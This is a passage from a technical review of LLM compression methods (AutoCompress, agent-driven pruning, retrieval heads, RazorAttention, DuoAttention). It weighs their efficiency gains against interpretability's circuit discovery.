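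*COMPACT* (Kwek and Yin, 2025) deletes the rarest tokens from the vocabulary, then the neurons that respond weakly to the remaining tokens. With about 20% of its parameters removed, Qwen 2.5-0.5B kept 92% of its average score, compared with 72% for the best of four competing methods. Kwek and Yin also point out that width pruning often leaves a model in a shape that standard software can't run, so the model needs custom code before it can be faster.

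Both methods score heads or neurons by how strongly they activate on general text, regardless of their function, and neither uses circuit discovery.

### AutoCompress

A parameter count is only a rough guide to speed. Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompress*, compare two models with 3.61 billion parameters each, one of which is narrower and deeper and takes 35% longer to respond on the same GPU. Their method therefore starts from limits on latency, throughput (tokens generated per second) or memory, and searches for a model that meets them:

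1. Run short test models in the software that will serve the finished model, and time each possible version of a layer. The predicted latency of a complete model is the sum of its layers' times plus a fixed overhead. A similar calculation predicts memory use.
2. Rank the original model's components by their activations and reorder the weights so that the highest-ranked come first. A narrower layer then simply keeps the first part of each matrix.
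3. Train a small network, the router, to choose the overall width and the size of each layer. Its choices begin as soft masks and sharpen during training.
4. Cut the chosen model out of the original and train it to imitate the original's predictions.

In step 3, the router minimises

KL divergence from the original + α · Σ [max(0, ρ − 1) + max(0, 0.98 − ρ)]

where ρ is the predicted cost divided by the limit, and the sum runs over the limits. Suppose the limit is 750 milliseconds. A model that needs 900 has a ρ of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.2. A model that needs 740 has no penalty, while one that needs only 600 has a penalty of 0.18, because it could have kept more of the original. Circuit searches with learned masks minimise nearly the same kind of objective, but they put the price on edges or nodes, whereas AutoCompress puts it on time and memory.

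Liang and colleagues tested the method on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Their baseline was Minitron, an existing pruning method, which they adapted to the same limits. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Use | Limits | Original model | Compressed model | AutoCompress score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game character, RTX 5070 | 750 ms, 4.0 GiB | 1,147 ms, 8.76 GiB | 740 ms, 3.93 GiB | 26.67% | 20.10% |
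| Coding assistant, RTX 5080 | 11.5 s, 13.96 GiB | 12.44 s, 23.67 GiB | 11.1 s, 13.61 GiB | 68.90% | 66.55% |
| Data centre, eight H100s | at least 7,330 tokens/s per GPU | 4,922 tokens/s per GPU | within the limit | 67.86% | 67.29% |

Both methods use the same initial activation ranking and recovery training, so better importance scores can't explain the differences in their results. AutoCompress can give every layer a different size, while the baseline makes all layers the same size. This flexibility added 6.57 points on the smallest GPU, where AutoCompress could also remove whole layers and the baseline couldn't, but only 0.57 points on the H100s. Meeting the tightest limits also reduces accuracy. The game character's model solves fewer than half of a set of grade-school maths problems.

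In a larger test, Liang and colleagues cut Nemotron 3.5 Super from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion so that it would fit on a single B200, a data-centre GPU with 180 GB of memory. They estimated that the original needs about 280 GB to serve texts of 131,072 tokens. The compressed model needs 178 GB for up to 16 such texts at once. Compression lowered the mean benchmark score from 57.58 to 54.74. The search and recovery training took about 64 hours on 128 GPUs, so they didn't run the baseline.

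This is a large, measured reduction in memory, but pruning may not be the easiest way to get it. Both models store each weight in 16 bits. Storing the original's weights in 8 bits would shrink them from about 240 GB to 120 GB, which would probably let that model fit without losing any parameters. Liang and colleagues don't make that comparison for this model, although they use 4-bit and 8-bit weights in the smaller tests.

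AutoCompress is highly automated. It makes models smaller and faster on real hardware by measuring activations, output error and serving costs, without searching for circuits.

### An agent that chooses what to prune

*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (Kodathala and Vunnam, January 2026) uses a language model agent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to make some of the decisions an engineer would otherwise make when pruning Qwen3 models. The agent prunes in rounds. In each round it receives two scores for every weight matrix, one based on Wanda and one on gradients, along with the results of its previous choice. It then picks matrices and removes a further 1% to 15% of the weights in each. If perplexity rises by more than 15%, the program undoes the round and prompts the agent to be more careful. This happened in two of 21 rounds on Qwen3-8B.

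Qwen3-8B scored 77.4% on MMLU before pruning. The agent's version, with 43% of the weights removed, scored 56.7%. The best baseline, magnitude pruning in a 4:8 pattern (four of every eight weights removed), scored 36.3%. On factual questions, the agent's version scored 25.2% and the baseline 1.3%.

The comparison doesn't show that the agent chose well, because the baseline differs in two other ways. The agent's method removes scattered weights and selects them within each matrix by Wanda's score, while the baseline removes weights in a fixed pattern and selects them by magnitude alone. Other tests of Wanda have shown that either difference can matter a lot. To test the agent's choices, Kodathala and Vunnam would need to compare it with Wanda at the same sparsity in every layer, and with a short program that always prunes the lowest-scoring matrices. They also report no gain in speed or memory,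 because scattered zeros rarely improve either on ordinary software.

### Heads that copy from far back

Interpretability has come closest to a measured efficiency gain in work on long texts. As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the key-value (KV) cache, grows with the text. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with eight sets of keys and values each, and each key or value is 128 two-byte numbers. That makes 32 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or 137 GB for a text of 1,048,576 tokens, which is far more than the model's weights.

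Most attention heads make little use of distant tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the ones that do. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head gets credit for a token of the needle if, while the model writes that token, the head attends most strongly to the same token inside the needle. The head's retrieval score is

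(needle tokens that the head copied) / (all needle tokens)

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if it reached 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads did. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a later study of these heads, uses the same kind of score.

Wu and colleagues then switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, which brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads did much less harm. In one test, the needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote a fluent answer but invented a different activity. The heads also mattered when a model wrote out its reasoning, probably because it has to look back at the question.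 Fine-tuned models had largely the same retrieval heads as the models they came from, so one search can cover a whole family of models.

### RazorAttention

*RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses heads like these to shrink the cache. It finds them by feeding the model 2,500 random tokens repeated four times. Random tokens have no meaning, so only the repetition can guide attention. The method keeps the full cache for the 14% of heads that attend most to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (induction heads), and for the 1% that attend most to that previous occurrence itself ("echo" heads).

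The other heads keep only the first four tokens, which many heads attend to when nothing else is relevant, and the most recent part of the text. For texts of more than 20,000 tokens, that part is one fifth of the total, so the cache shrinks to about 15% + 85% × 1/5 = 32% of its original size.

RazorAttention averages the keys and values of dropped tokens into a single "compensation token", which counts once for each dropped token in the attention calculation. This resembles mean ablation, except that the average comes from the current text instead of a separate dataset.

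Across 15 long-text tasks, Qwen1.5-7B averaged 36.03 with the full cache and 35.87 with RazorAttention. H2O, which discards tokens that have received little attention so far, averaged 34.16. Tang and colleagues also ran the control that many circuit-based pruning studies lack. On one question-answering task, without compensation tokens, they kept the full cache for different sets of heads and only the last 4,000 tokens for the rest:

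| Heads with a full cache | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 46.94% |
| Retrieval heads | 45.48% |
| Random heads | 40.70% |
| None | 40.81% |

In RazorAttention, keeping the full cache for randomly chosen heads gave no benefit. By contrast, when Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama for Python, random choices did as well as informed ones after retraining. RazorAttention doesn't retrain the model, so the other heads can't learn to take over retrieving information from earlier in the context.

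### DuoAttention: a pruning mask over memory

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, learn which heads need the full cache instead of inferring it from where the heads attend. Each set of keys and values gets a gate α between 0 and 1, and during the search its output is

α · (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) · (attention to the first and most recent tokens)

This is the mask from circuit discovery and pruning, m·a + (1 − m)·ã, with short-range attention as the replacement ã. The method also freezes the weights, starts every gate at 1, penalises the sum of the gates and rounds them at the end. The loss compares the model's final internal state with that of the original while the model recalls ten random passkeys hidden in a long text. Llama-3-8B has only 256 gates to learn, and 2,000 training steps are enough. Xiao and colleagues say they took the idea from a method for pruning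 image networks.

A gate of 0 limits the head to a short memory but keeps its weights, whereas a pruning mask deletes the head. Unlike the values used in interchange ablation, the short-memory output takes little compute on any prompt because it needs only tokens already in the cache. The search therefore tests each head under the conditions it will face in use.

Xiao and colleagues measured these maximum gains on a single A100 GPU:

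| Model | Share with full cache | Memory reduction | Faster generation | Faster reading of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 2.55× | 2.18× | 1.73× |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 1.67× | 1.50× | 1.63× |

The gains grow with the length of the text and are small for short prompts. When Xiao and colleagues compared text lengths, they extrapolated the figures for runs that exceeded the GPU's memory. Accuracy barely changed. With half of the full cache, Llama-3-70B's score on a programming test fell from 47.9% to 47.1%, while H2O scored 32.1% with the same amount of cache. They also fitted 3.3 million tokens on one GPU, 6.4 times the usual number, but most of that increase came from storing the cache in 4 bits instead of 16.

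Llama-3-8B saves less because groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, and the whole group needs the full cache if any of its heads does. If 15% of heads needed the full cache and were spread at random, about 48% of the groups would contain at least one such head.

Learned gates also found the right heads much more accurately than attention patterns did when Xiao and colleagues tested both approaches on Mistral-7B with the same hidden passkeys. This isn't quite a test of RazorAttention, which uses repeated random tokens, but it suggests that a procedure borrowed from pruning improved on one from interpretability, even though Guangxuan Xiao, the lead author, had also co-written the original study of retrieval heads.

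### Why a set of heads is not a circuit

The parts of a circuit work together to do a task, whereas a search for retrieval heads scores each head separately for one behavior. The search doesn't identify the components that determine what a head attends to, or those that use what it copies. Switching the heads off shows that retrieval depends on them, but nobody has shown that they could do it without the rest of the model. RazorAttention and DuoAttention both keep every other head and every MLP running.

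In the induction circuit, for example, the earlier head looks back only one token, so it needs only a short cache, while the later head needs the full cache. To save memory, an engineer needs to know how far back each head looks, but can ignore how the two heads connect to form a circuit.

Still, these methods do better on the five questions than H3, which was only inspired by induction heads. RazorAttention scores heads by their behaviour and uses the scores, which is enough for the first question on a loose reading. The gains hold on varied tasks in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and RazorAttention's choice of heads beat a random one. Separate teams at Huawei and MIT reached the same basic result, that most heads can work with a short memory.

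In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of interpretability, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still present retrieval heads as the example of circuit discovery making models more efficient to run, though calling this circuit discovery stretches the term. Most of the other methods they list for faster inference rank model parts by activation size or similar quantities. They also warn that detailed causal analysis requires a prohibitive amount of computation in models with more than 100 billion parameters. Finding retrieval heads requires much less computation, since it takes only some ordinary runs of the model or a short training run for a few hundred gates.

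The survey doesn't establish whether companies use either method in their products, and newer designs may leave less to save. The two smaller Nemotron models that Liang and colleagues compressed each have 52 layers, but only six use attention. Another 23 use Mamba, a state space model like those behind H3, so they need no growing cache.
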